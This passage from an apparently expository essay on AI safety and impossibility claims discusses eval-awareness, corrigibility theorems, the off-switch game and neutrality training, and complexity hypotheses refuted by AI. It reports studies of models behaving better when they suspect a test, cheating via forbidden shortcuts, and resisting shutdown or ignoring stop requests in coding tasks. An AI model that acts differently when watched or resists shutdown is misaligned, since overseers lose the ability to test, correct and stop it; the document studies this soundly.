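Correcting the proportions works only if a system responds to an input the same way whether or not that input is part of a test. A model that can recognise tests might respond differently. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, note that models often state that they are being evaluated, speculate about the evaluation's purpose and occasionally change their behaviour in response.

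Suppose an AI model passes 10,000 tests but shows signs of suspecting a test in 90% of them, and it never suspects a test in ordinary use. Only 1,000 of the tests resemble ordinary use in this respect, so the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.03% to 0.3%. Even this figure is too low if the model sometimes suspects a test without showing it.

But suspicion doesn't always change behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen compared how six AI models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. A correct description changed its success rate substantially, and an incorrect one moved it in the opposite direction.

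*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, in an environment that tempts AI agents to cheat. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely changed the behaviour of the earlier Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work covers a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, though, a tester whose setup gave the same hint would underestimate Fable 5.2's rate of cheating by a factor of about five, and running more tests of the same kind wouldn't correct the error.

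Monitoring AI models in real use avoids the need for tests that resemble real use. Developers often have one AI agent review another's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. But the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on pre-release tests, that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

### What formal proof can do

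A proof that a system behaves well on every input holds whether or not the system can detect that it is being tested. In formal verification, a computer checks such a proof. The usual objection has been that writing the proof takes too much skilled work, though researchers have done it for some complicated software. CSER gives the example of a proof that an operating system is correctly implemented. The objection weakens as AI models become able to do more of the work, and nobody has to trust the models, because a computer checks every step of the proof.

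A proof checker can be far less capable than whoever found the proof. The program that checks Lean proofs, for example, couldn't discover a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. So if an AI has to supply a proof of safety with each program it writes, a simple checker can supervise it, though the checker will reject safe programs for which the AI finds no proof. This counts against Gumbau Mezquita's argument that anything capable of supervising a general AI must itself be a general AI, which would need a supervisor of its own, and so on.

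Making proofs easier to produce helps most with software that people or AI agents write to be verified. It may help less with a trained network, because the network could have a safety property that no one, however skilled, could prove in a proof short enough to write down.

A second objection still stands, that somebody has to write down what the proof should establish. Mathematicians agree on exactly what Goldbach's conjecture says, but nobody has a comparable definition of harm. Alfonseca and colleagues assume one for the sake of argument, and Pérez-Acle replaces it with a specified operation. Melo and colleagues assume that someone has programmed the judge, and say that defining it is the main difficulty in practice. If the judge approves a harmful output, the filter lets it through, and the proof that the system always satisfies the judge is still correct.

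Yao makes the related point that people use machine learning for tasks whose rules they can't fully write down. Yao concludes that learning to be safe is logically impossible. This goes too far, because a system can learn more from examples than anyone has written down. Formal verification, however, does need written rules.

Developers can write precise rules for narrower aims, such as limiting an agent to a list of approved actions. Pérez-Acle advises requiring a program to do something observable, such as calling an audit function before it changes any file, because a finite record can then show that it complied. An agent could follow every such rule and still do harm in a way nobody had thought to forbid.

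## Which assumption the corrigibility theorems ask us to give up

An agent can have a reason to resist shutdown even if it places no value on its own survival. Suppose it expects to achieve 10 units of its goal if it keeps running and 0 if its operators shut it down. There is a 30% chance that they will press the shutdown button, and disabling the button would reduce the agent's total by 1 unit. The agent expects 0.7 × 10 = 7 units if it leaves the button alone and 10 − 1 = 9 if it disables it. An agent that maximises its expected total will therefore disable the button, whether its goal is to make paperclips or cure patients.

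If the agent lost more than 3 units by disabling the button, it would leave the button alone. Designers want an agent that leaves the button alone whatever the numbers are, and several theorems show that this conflicts with standard assumptions about rational choice. Those assumptions describe how an agent chooses, so designers may be able to build an agent that violates them. They would then have to ask what else the agent loses by doing so.

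### Utility indifference

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it does at least four things. It tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to correct it, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves their ability to correct it even as it changes itself or builds other systems. To make the problem manageable, they concentrate on a shutdown button and set five requirements:

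1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. Any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The obvious remedy is to reward the agent for shutting down, but this works only if the reward falls within a certain range. In the example, the agent still gains by disabling the button if shutdown is worth less than about 6.7 units. If shutdown is worth more than about 11.4, the agent gains by pressing the button itself, even after losing a unit to do so. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, the reward can be too low or too high in this way. The safe range shrinks as the agent loses less by interfering with the button. If interfering uses up only 0.1 units, the range is about 9.7 to 10.1. The range also moves whenever the agent's prospects change.

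A technique that Armstrong (2010) proposed in *Utility indifference* keeps the reward exactly right. In the 2015 version, an agent that sees the button pressed gets its utility for shutting down plus a correction:

correction = (normal utility it would expect if nobody pressed the button) − (shutdown utility it expects if somebody does).

The two cases then have the same expected value, so the agent can't gain by moving from one to the other. In the example, both are worth 10 if the agent leaves the button alone and 9 if it disables the button. The agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, and it won't give up any value to make a press more or less likely. Until then, it acts exactly like an agent that believes nobody will ever press the button.

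An agent with that belief has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery, and the effort of making the machinery obey the button would lower its utility by 0.01. Its shutdown utility may include a penalty of 1,000 for machinery that keeps running after a press. But the correction subtracts whatever shutdown utility the agent expects, so it adds the 1,000 back. The agent expects a utility of 10 without the stop command and 9.99 with it, so it leaves the command out. This violates the fourth requirement, and the same reasoning applies to repairing a broken button.

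The agent can also have an odd reason to press the button itself. Suppose it gets 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it first builds a device that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent expects 10. Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this.

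The agent's neglect of the button is harder to fix. Until the button is pressed, the agent acts exactly as if it had only its normal goal, so it can't sacrifice any of that goal to preserve the button. The fourth requirement therefore conflicts with a strict reading of the fifth. Relaxing the fifth seems sensible, but nobody has established how much of its normal goal a corrigible agent should sacrifice. An agent that put preserving the button above everything else might waste its resources checking it again and again.

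The 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues reports failed proposals and contains no general proof that corrigibility is impossible. They suspect that no simple combination of a normal and a shutdown utility function will work, but they call the field "wide open". *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* points out that their results follow directly from the maximisation of expected utility, so the results may not apply to an agent that chooses in some other way.

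### Thornley's three theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley set out to identify the assumptions that cause the trouble. He leaves aside repairs and successors, and asks only for an agent that shuts down when somebody presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In his first theorem, the agent can try to prevent the press, leave the button alone or try to cause the press, and its choice affects only the probability of the press. The theorem assumes six things about the agent:

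- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- If it prefers A to B, it prefers a higher chance of A and a lower chance of B.
- If it is indifferent between two outcomes, it doesn't care how probability is divided between them.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, and judges each action by what it predicts it would do next.
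- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about the results.

Such an agent tries to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers to keep running, and tries to get the button pressed if it prefers to shut down. A designer who keeps all six conditions therefore needs an agent with no preference between running and shutting down.

The second theorem shows how rarely that happens. It keeps the first two conditions and adds completeness, which means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If it is exactly indifferent, any improvement to one option, however small, makes it prefer that option. Suppose an agent wants to discover facts and can find between 0 and 5 of them in either a short life or a long one. It prefers more facts to fewer in lives of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long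 one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of them.

The third theorem shows that the time and effort tampering usually takes will not reliably deter an agent. It again assumes completeness and the first two conditions, and adds that the agent ranks two lives equally if they have the same achievements at every step and the same time of shutdown. If such an agent will accept less now for more later, it will in some cases also give up something now to prevent or cause a later shutdown. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and places no value on a step with no discoveries. It would then sacrifice the 50 facts to avoid a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. A more patient agent would sacrifice more, and people need patient agents for long tasks.

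Thornley uses the theorems as a list of assumptions that might be dropped. An agent that never thought a step ahead, or didn't want better chances of getting what it prefers, would be of little use. Utility indifference drops the first condition, but it has the failures described above. Training an aversion to tampering would remove the sixth condition, but Thornley doubts anyone could confirm that the aversion was general and strong enough. He therefore looks at completeness, which seems as harmless as the additivity von Neumann assumed in his hidden-variables proof.

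### Giving up completeness

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents that have preferences only between lives of the same length. Such an agent prefers a long life with five facts to a long life with four, but has no preference between any short life and any long one, however good or bad either is. Thornley uses "no preference" to mean that the agent chooses between them at random.

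This differs from indifference. Thornley imagines someone who picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always picks mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. These choices are ordinary, but no one can represent them by giving each flavour a single number, because pistachio would need the same number as both mints while one mint needed a higher number than the other.

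If the agent can fix the length of its life for certain, it picks a length at random and then takes the best life of that length. In practice, most actions only change the probabilities of different lengths. Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, the agent then maximises expected utility as if it were certain it couldn't affect when it shuts down. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) test this in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* with choices like the following.

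| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if shutdown is early | Score if shutdown is late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things alone | 65% | 3 | 9 | 5.1 |
| Work on delaying shutdown | 25% | 1 | 7 | 5.5 |

An ordinary maximiser tries to delay shutdown because doing so raises its expected score from 5.1 to 5.5. A neutral agent compares the scores for each shutdown time separately. Working on the delay lowers the score by 2 points for both times, so the neutral agent does not try to delay shutdown.

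To train neutrality, Thornley and colleagues use a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing lives of the same length. The agent can't see or remember its earlier choices, so it can vary them only by choosing at random. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley and colleagues (2025) first got this to work with simple agents in gridworlds, small grids where an agent collects coins and can press a button to delay its shutdown. Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks and tested them in gridworlds they hadn't seen. These agents varied the length of their lives and, given the lengths they chose, did 11% to 17% better than agents trained with an ordinary reward.

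Cullen and colleagues also trained four fairly small language models on questions about when to shut down. On a scale where 1 means an even split between choosing the shorter and the longer life, the models scored between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with less than 0.06 after ordinary training. (A model that chose the longer life 70% of the time would score 0.88.) Questions like the one in the table were a harder test, because the models had trained only on choices whose outcomes were certain. On these questions, the share of answers that gave something up to influence shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than after ordinary training. In theory a neutral agent never makes that trade, so the training had only part of the intended effect. The models were also answering questions about a hypothetical shutdown, not facing a real one.

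Decision theorists' standard objection to incomplete preferences is that a series of trades can leave the agent paying for something it could have had for free. An agent that foresaw this might complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley answers that it can instead make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but designers only need to be able to train an agent to do it.

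Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutral agents perform worse. If an agent can collect 1 coin in a short life and 100 in a long one, a neutral agent still chooses the length at random. If it picks each length half the time, it collects about 50 coins on average, while an ordinary agent collects 100. Cullen and colleagues still give it a perfect usefulness score because, as they acknowledge, they compare it only with the best it could have done in a life of the same length. Random choice should matter less outside gridworlds, where few actions determine for certain how long an agent lives. But the agent in the table still forgoes 0.4 points, and it would forgo more if the task depended more on its survival.

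Neutrality also shares a weakness with utility indifference. An agent that never sacrifices anything to change its chance of shutdown won't do so to repair a broken button, unless its preferences between lives of equal length happen to favour repairs. Giving up completeness may therefore produce an agent that tolerates shutdown, which is Thornley's narrower aim, without making it fully corrigible.

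### Other assumptions to drop

Researchers have proposed other designs, each of which gives up something different.

| Design | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| An agent that is unsure what its operator wants | Certainty about its own goal |
| An agent that wants to shut down | The requirement not to seek shutdown |
| An impatient agent | Willingness to wait for larger gains |
| An agent that gets a reward for deferring to people | Indifference to tampering as such |

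*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to do what a human wants but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. Waiting is worth 7 if the human always decides correctly, because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm. If the human decides wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 7 − 10*e*, so the robot should wait if *e* is below 30%. A robot that is certain its action is good gains nothing by waiting.

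*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The robot's incentive to leave the switch alone also depends on the human seeing what is going on. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that an AI assistant can have new incentives to disable the switch when it and the human each observe only part of the situation.

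Soares and colleagues had already warned that the agent might be uncertain about the wrong thing. If its programmers told it to maximise people's inner satisfaction, it might be uncertain whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving the agent the goal of being shut down. They expect that if it ever learned to escape human control, it would shut itself down rather than harm anyone. But an agent that can't press its own shutdown button might do harm to make people press it, as Soares and colleagues feared. Goldstein and Robinson consider this less serious than it sounds. Making the agent impatient would weaken its reasons to tamper, but would also make it worse at long tasks.

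Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, starts with an impossibility theorem about agents that maximise a single stream of reward. No reward function meets all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every setting where such an agent can shut itself down, overwrite its reward with a higher one, and earn reward from outcomes that people consider catastrophic. Nayebi then gives an agent five separate scores, in order of importance: waiting for human approval, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible side effects, and doing the task.

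The scores are weighted so that success at the task can't make up for disobedience. For example, if the task score lies between −1 and 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 can satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Acting without approval then loses the agent 14 points, while it could gain at most 8 + 3 + 2 = 13 on truth, side effects and the task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining uncertainty and incomplete preferences with a stricter ranking, in which no amount of a lower good outweighs a higher one.

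Nayebi's agent still maximises a weighted sum of its scores, so keeping the scores separate can't fully explain its good behaviour. The game in which it succeeds has no action that overwrites the reward, and the first score rewards waiting for its own sake. Nayebi gives up the sixth condition of Thornley's first theorem, because this agent's preferences depend on whether it has tampered with the switch.

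Nayebi proves that, for a single round, the best policy always waits for approval, keeps the switch available and tells the truth. If the agent has learned the scores imperfectly, the chance of a violation is at most proportional to the errors. But somebody has to approve every action, which would be slow for an agent that takes thousands of steps. Obedience alone also doesn't make the agent beneficial. To show that it is, Nayebi relies on a result from Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023), which holds only if people switch the agent off whenever they should expect its action to do more harm than good.

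A further theorem covers many rounds, including agents that build others with the same scores. Its conditions turn out to require extreme impatience. Let γ be the value of a reward one round from now, relative to the same reward today. The theorem requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2*W*γ/(1 − γ), where *W* is the sum of the weights, with the last one multiplied by the largest possible task score. One margin is smaller than the fourth weight, α₄, while *W* is larger than 4α₄. The requirement therefore implies

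α₄ > 8α₄γ/(1 − γ),

which is true only if γ is below 1/9. Such an agent values a reward ten rounds away at less than a billionth of the same reward today. The guarantee also weakens quickly. For ten rounds and a γ of 0.1, the upper limit on the chance of a violation contains a factor of about 1.1 billion, so the errors in the learned scores would have to be minute.

Nayebi also considers agents that an attacker has altered. No algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, by the usual reduction from the halting problem. Nayebi states that a randomised check can decide this quickly for a limited number of steps. That seems too strong if the check has to establish that the probability of a violation is exactly zero. An agent could pick random values for the variables in a logical formula and misbehave if they make the formula true.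 The probability of a violation is then zero only if no values make the formula true, and nobody knows a fast way to check that for every formula.

### Whether trained models fit the theorems

Thornley's theorems describe an agent whose preferences stay the same from one situation to the next. Developers don't write such preferences into today's AI models, and training may not produce them. In October 2026 Cullen and colleagues reported that some of their earlier results with language models were partly due to the order of the answer options. An agent that cared only about outcomes would have ignored that order. The researchers reran the experiments with the order randomised.

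Thorstad doubts that the sixth condition fits an agent that people have asked to stop. His dog prefers to eat whatever it finds on a walk, but drops it when asked. An AI model might likewise prefer to carry on working until someone asks it to stop. The request is evidence that carrying on would do harm, and an agent that respects people's wishes has a further reason to comply. The theorem doesn't show that future agents will lack that respect. But Thornley offers neutrality as a safeguard in case training fails to instil that respect, so Thorstad's objection weakens the theorem as evidence of danger more than it weakens the case for neutrality.

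Thorstad also discusses a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár. The theorem assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in training. In an unfamiliar situation with many ways to continue and one way to stop, the agent will then probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies that what models learn in training carries over to new cases. For example, a model that refuses to steal a garden snake will probably refuse to steal an albino one.

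Thorstad reviews a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models solved maths problems and learned partway through that continuing would shut them down. Three of the most capable (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Explicitly telling the models to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% or less for the OpenAI models, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained how to comply. It also disappeared when the team told the models that a more capable system would replace them, which is hard to reconcile with a stable desire to survive.

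Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted requests to stop into recordings of coding work and gave seven newer models a way to check that the requests were genuine. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply between 0.8% and 3.6% of the time, depending on the source of the recordings. Individual models varied more; Qwen 3.8 27B, for example, failed in 0.9% of tests from one source and 11.7% from another. Four of the seven models always complied in the sessions recorded from real developers.

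Models that didn't comply often said they wanted to finish the task, as the agent in the opening example would. Others doubted the request was genuine, and some continued even after confirming that it was. In all three settings, non-compliance was lowest when the message said the task had been cancelled, as one would expect if unfinished work was an important cause. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, though, and in one setting about half of the non-compliant responses gave none.

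When Biyani and colleagues removed the means of checking requests, every model complied less often in at least one setting. In one setting, Claude Fable 5's non-compliance rate rose from 0% to 23%. In another test, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests, while Fable 5 stopped for one. The theorems about shutdown buttons don't address this problem because they assume that whoever presses the button has the right to.

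An agent that met the theorems' assumptions and wanted to keep running would resist shutdown whenever it gained by resisting, but most of these models usually stop. Training on longer and harder tasks might make their preferences more consistent, and the theorems more relevant. The models also had little to lose by stopping in these tests. In the opening example, the incentive to disable the button grows in proportion to what the agent would lose, so low rates of resistance in routine coding work are weak evidence about how a model would act if it had much more to lose.

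## How often claimed limits have fallen, and for what reasons

Someone who can't tell whether a new impossibility argument applies to real systems may want to know how earlier ones turned out. Von Neumann's proof excluded fewer hidden-variable theories than physicists had thought, the minimum energy of computing turned out to apply only to erasing information, and restored pulses avoid the minimum energy of a quantum gate, at least in theory. These three cases alone don't show that most limits fall, because they fell for different reasons and other limits have stood for decades.

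### Two false hypotheses

Computer scientists can rarely prove that a problem takes a long time to solve. They usually assume that a few well-studied problems are hard and deduce that others must be hard too. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented an algorithm, discovered by Anthropic's Claude, that refutes two of these assumptions.

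The first assumption was about 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In the list −9, −2, 1, 5, 8, three numbers do, because −9 + 1 + 8 = 0. The textbook method sorts the list and then, for each number, looks for two others that cancel it out. Each search starts from both ends of the list and moves inwards. With *n* numbers, each search takes about *n* steps, so the method takes about *n*² steps in total.

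The second was about all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), the problem of finding the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network, such as the junctions on a road map. A standard method takes each junction in turn and checks, for every pair of junctions, whether going through it shortens the route between them. For *n* junctions, that takes about *n*³ checks.

The standard methods for 3SUM and APSP take about *n*² and *n*³ steps, and decades of work had improved on them by less than any fixed power of *n*. The 3SUM and APSP hypotheses are that no method can lower these exponents by any fixed amount. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives Bill Gasarch's reasons for believing them, which he wrote down around 2024. Many people had tried and failed to find faster methods, and he thought none existed. He wished for a theorem like the one that supports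 P ≠ NP, by which a fast method for one problem would give fast methods for everything in NP. The only comparable support for each hypothesis was a group of 15 to 20 equivalent problems.

Both problems were known to reduce to one about triangles in networks, which amounts to multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers when only some entries of the product are wanted. Fast multiplication methods compute every entry, so they seemed useless here. Claude's algorithm uses one of these methods but skips the steps needed only for unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the same idea with other multiplication methods, without success. The failed attempts were therefore weaker evidence of a limit than they seemed, since even people with the right approach had missed the version that works.

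The new algorithm solves 3SUM in about *n*^1.9992 steps, which is fewer than *n*² by a factor of *n*^0.0008. For a billion numbers, this factor is

(10^9)^0.0008 = 10^0.0072 ≈ 1.017,

a saving of about 1.6%. To halve the number of steps, the list would need about 10^376 numbers. The exponent for shortest paths falls from 3 to 2.9995, which saves about 0.7% for a million junctions. Even these figures ignore constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous", so the textbook methods are still faster on any realistic input. They expect that better exponents are possible. For now, though, a programmer who had used the hypotheses to predict running times would have no reason to change the predictions.

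### What happened to the results that relied on them

Many results show that other problems are hard if the 3SUM or APSP hypothesis is true, but they are no longer evidence that those problems are hard. A reduction uses a fast method for one problem to solve another. Whether each of those problems has also become easier depends on the direction of the reduction.

Any problem that reduces to 3SUM or APSP now has a faster algorithm too. Examples include the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable selection of items that fits a given capacity, and a standard way of comparing tree-structured documents. If the only known reduction goes the other way, the problem has lost the evidence that it is hard but has not gained a faster algorithm. For example, nobody knows how to decide in substantially fewer than *n*² steps whether any three of *n* points in the plane lie on a line, and that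 limit may well be real.

Researchers can look for weaker assumptions to replace the false ones. Alman and Vassilevska Williams suggest that the triangle problem may still be hard when the network's three groups of points are about the same size, a case their method doesn't speed up. Gasarch proposes *n*^1.5 as the new barrier for 3SUM, while allowing that an AI may later get slightly below it.

A third assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, fell later the same month. Under this hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard problem about satisfying logical formulas, grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI published an algorithm that is faster than that. Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true. For example, the new algorithm doesn't help with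 the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. It also doesn't settle whether P ≠ NP, which several of the AI theorems assume.

### A correct theorem about a simpler machine

Some proved limits on 3SUM still hold despite the new algorithm. One theorem shows that a method needs about *n*² tests if its only tests compare combinations of up to three of the numbers. Claude's algorithm uses other operations, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The best-known AI theorems with a similarly narrow scope are in *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert.

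The simplest perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. It can't compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. With weights *a* and *b* and a threshold *t*, it would have to satisfy four conditions:

- With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the output must be 0, so *t* ≥ 0.
- With only the first input on, *a* > *t*.
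- With only the second on, *b* > *t*.
- With both on, *a* + *b* ≤ *t*.

The second and third conditions give *a* + *b* > 2*t*, which is at least *t* because *t* isn't negative. This contradicts the fourth.

Minsky and Papert proved more general results about perceptrons that weigh the outputs of many detectors, each of which covers part of an image. For example, such a perceptron can't tell whether the number of black points is odd unless at least one detector covers the whole image.

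Adding a layer of units that receive all the inputs removes the difficulty. For exclusive or, one unit can fire if at least one input is on, and another if both are. The output unit then fires if the first does and the second doesn't. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because they assume limits on the inputs each detector receives.

Researchers already knew in 1969 that layered networks could compute functions that single-layer perceptrons could not, but they had no good way to train them. Minsky and Papert's intuition was that extending their work to several layers would be sterile, though they called this an important research question. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a method called backpropagation could train layered networks to do useful things, and today's language models have many layers. The theorems about perceptrons are still correct,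 but the intuition about layered networks, which was never part of the proofs, was wrong.

### Is human behaviour a hard case?

A recent dispute is about whether a theorem on learning in general applies to learning from people. The theorem comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave in different situations and can use any machine-learning method, present or future. Her task is to find a program that picks human-like behaviour at least somewhat more often than chance. They argue this is intractable, meaning the time required grows impossibly fast as the situations get more complex. They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

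The proof relies on a puzzle that other researchers had shown to be intractable. It supplies examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to decide which. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a learning method always finds a program that beats chance if a short, accurate one exists.
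2. Give it the puzzle's examples and test the resulting program on new ones.
3. If the program beats chance, the first case is true. Otherwise the second is.
4. The method has therefore solved an intractable problem, so no fast method of this kind exists.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the word "always" in the first step. The puzzle's examples can come from almost any source that a computer can sample quickly, but human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players, for example, make legal moves. So a method could learn from human data and still fail on the puzzle.

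Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by replacing human behaviour with the labelled photographs in ImageNet. The mathematics stays the same and seems to prove that no program can learn to classify the photographs, but neural networks learned to do so in 2012. The same reasoning would also rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones, which is trivial.

Dr. Ingenia's ideal conditions were meant to make the result a lower bound on how hard the real task is. Guerzhoy replies that perfect data makes her task easier than the real one, but having to learn from any source makes it harder, so the result isn't a lower bound.

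Encryption is a hard case within human behaviour, but it doesn't repair the proof. People can encrypt messages with a secret key, and nobody without the key could learn to predict the output. An AI system could therefore resemble a human mind without being able to predict it, since other people can't.

Guerzhoy claims only that the proof leaves open whether learning from human data is tractable, and he seems to be right. Language models predict what people write far better than chance, which is some evidence that at least this part of human behaviour isn't among the hard cases. Van Rooij and colleagues would need an argument that the rest of human behaviour is among them.

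### A limit that codes have approached but not passed

In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that every noisy communication channel of a broad kind has a capacity. Below that rate, a suitable code can make errors as rare as one likes. Above it, no code can. If a channel flips 10% of the bits at random, its capacity is

1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53,

so 1,000 transmitted bits can reliably carry at most about 530 bits of data. Simple codes do much worse than this. Sending every bit three times and taking a majority vote carries only 333 bits, of which 2.8% still come out wrong.

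Shannon proved that good codes exist without giving a practical way to decode them. For decades the best decoding methods required too much computing above the cutoff rate, which is lower than Shannon's limit, and many engineers came to regard the cutoff rate as the practical limit. On a standard model of a radio channel, with one data bit for every two bits sent, staying within the cutoff rate takes about 70% more signal power than Shannon's minimum. In 1993 Claude Berrou and colleagues presented turbo codes, which needed only about 12% more than the minimum. In 2001 Sae-Young Chung and colleagues simulated a code that needed less than 1% more, and no code has gone below the minimum.

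The practical limit depended on what engineers knew how to decode, so a better decoder was enough to exceed it. To send data faster than Shannon's limit allows, engineers have to change the channel. Dial-up modems reached 33,600 bits a second on analogue telephone lines. Later modems could receive up to 56,000 because internet providers connected to the telephone network digitally, which removed a source of noise.

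One conjectured limit in computer science has also held up. OpenAI's release of mathematical results in October 2026 included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than one of the main approximation methods is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can do so in every case.

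### What a list of past limits can show

Gasarch keeps an informal score for four of his favourite hardness assumptions. Three turned out to be false and one, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true. The count of fallen limits depended heavily on its date. At the start of September 2026 none of the four had been proved or refuted, so the count would have been zero, but two months later it was three. Four cases chosen by one person also can't establish a rate.

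Counting only the settled cases will tend to overstate how often claimed limits fall. One counterexample is enough to disprove a false limit, but a true one may stay unproved for centuries, because a proof has to rule out infinitely many algorithms, as Fortnow observed in Computational Complexity (2018).

People also remember claimed limits that failed better than those that held. Physicists still argue about von Neumann's proof because so many of them believed it, but hardly anyone records that an engineer checked a design against Shannon's formula and dropped it. Lists of breakthroughs similarly leave out failed attempts. Fortnow (2026) points out in *Open No More* that the 372 problems solved in OpenAI's release were under 10% of those its AI had tried. More than 3,300 others remained unsolved, and few people will ever hear which ones.

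Nobody can say what share of claimed limits fall, because no well-known study has made a fair count. Such a study would list claimed limits before anyone knew how they would turn out, and then follow all of them.

The cases are more useful for judging which part of a claim is likely to fail. The proved statements about perceptrons and channels survived, since better tools don't make a valid theorem false. The forecasts of what people would manage to build failed, and such forecasts can be wrong in either direction. Gasarch (2026) recalls in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that in 2006 he expected a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture by 2011, which was far too early. In January 2026 he thought it would take another 10 to 20 years, and it took less than one. A forecast of difficulty depends on who is working on a problem and with what tools, and AI has changed both.

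An unproved hypothesis like P ≠ NP falls between a theorem and a forecast. In *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, Barak (2012) warns against too much scepticism about such questions and agrees with Aaronson that other sciences would by now have declared P ≠ NP a law of nature. Since October 2026, a long failure to find a fast algorithm looks like weaker evidence that none exists. But P ≠ NP has more support than the 3SUM hypothesis had, because a fast method for any one of the hardest problems in NP would solve them all, including many that people in different fields have worked on for unrelated reasons. An AI theorem that assumes only P ≠ NP therefore has a fairly safe premise, though the theorem's bridging assumptions may be false.

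## How to assess a new impossibility claim step by step

Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, argues that no procedure for verifying alignment can have three desirable properties at once. Großmann cites the result as evidence that alignment isn't solvable. The paper's first version, posted in March 2026, is a useful exercise because its main conclusion survives even though parts of the proof fail. The questions below are best asked in order, since a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones pointless.

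### What exactly is ruled out?

Agarwal's verifier examines a system and either certifies it as aligned or doesn't. The three properties are:

- soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system;
- generality: its verdict covers every possible input, not just a tested range;
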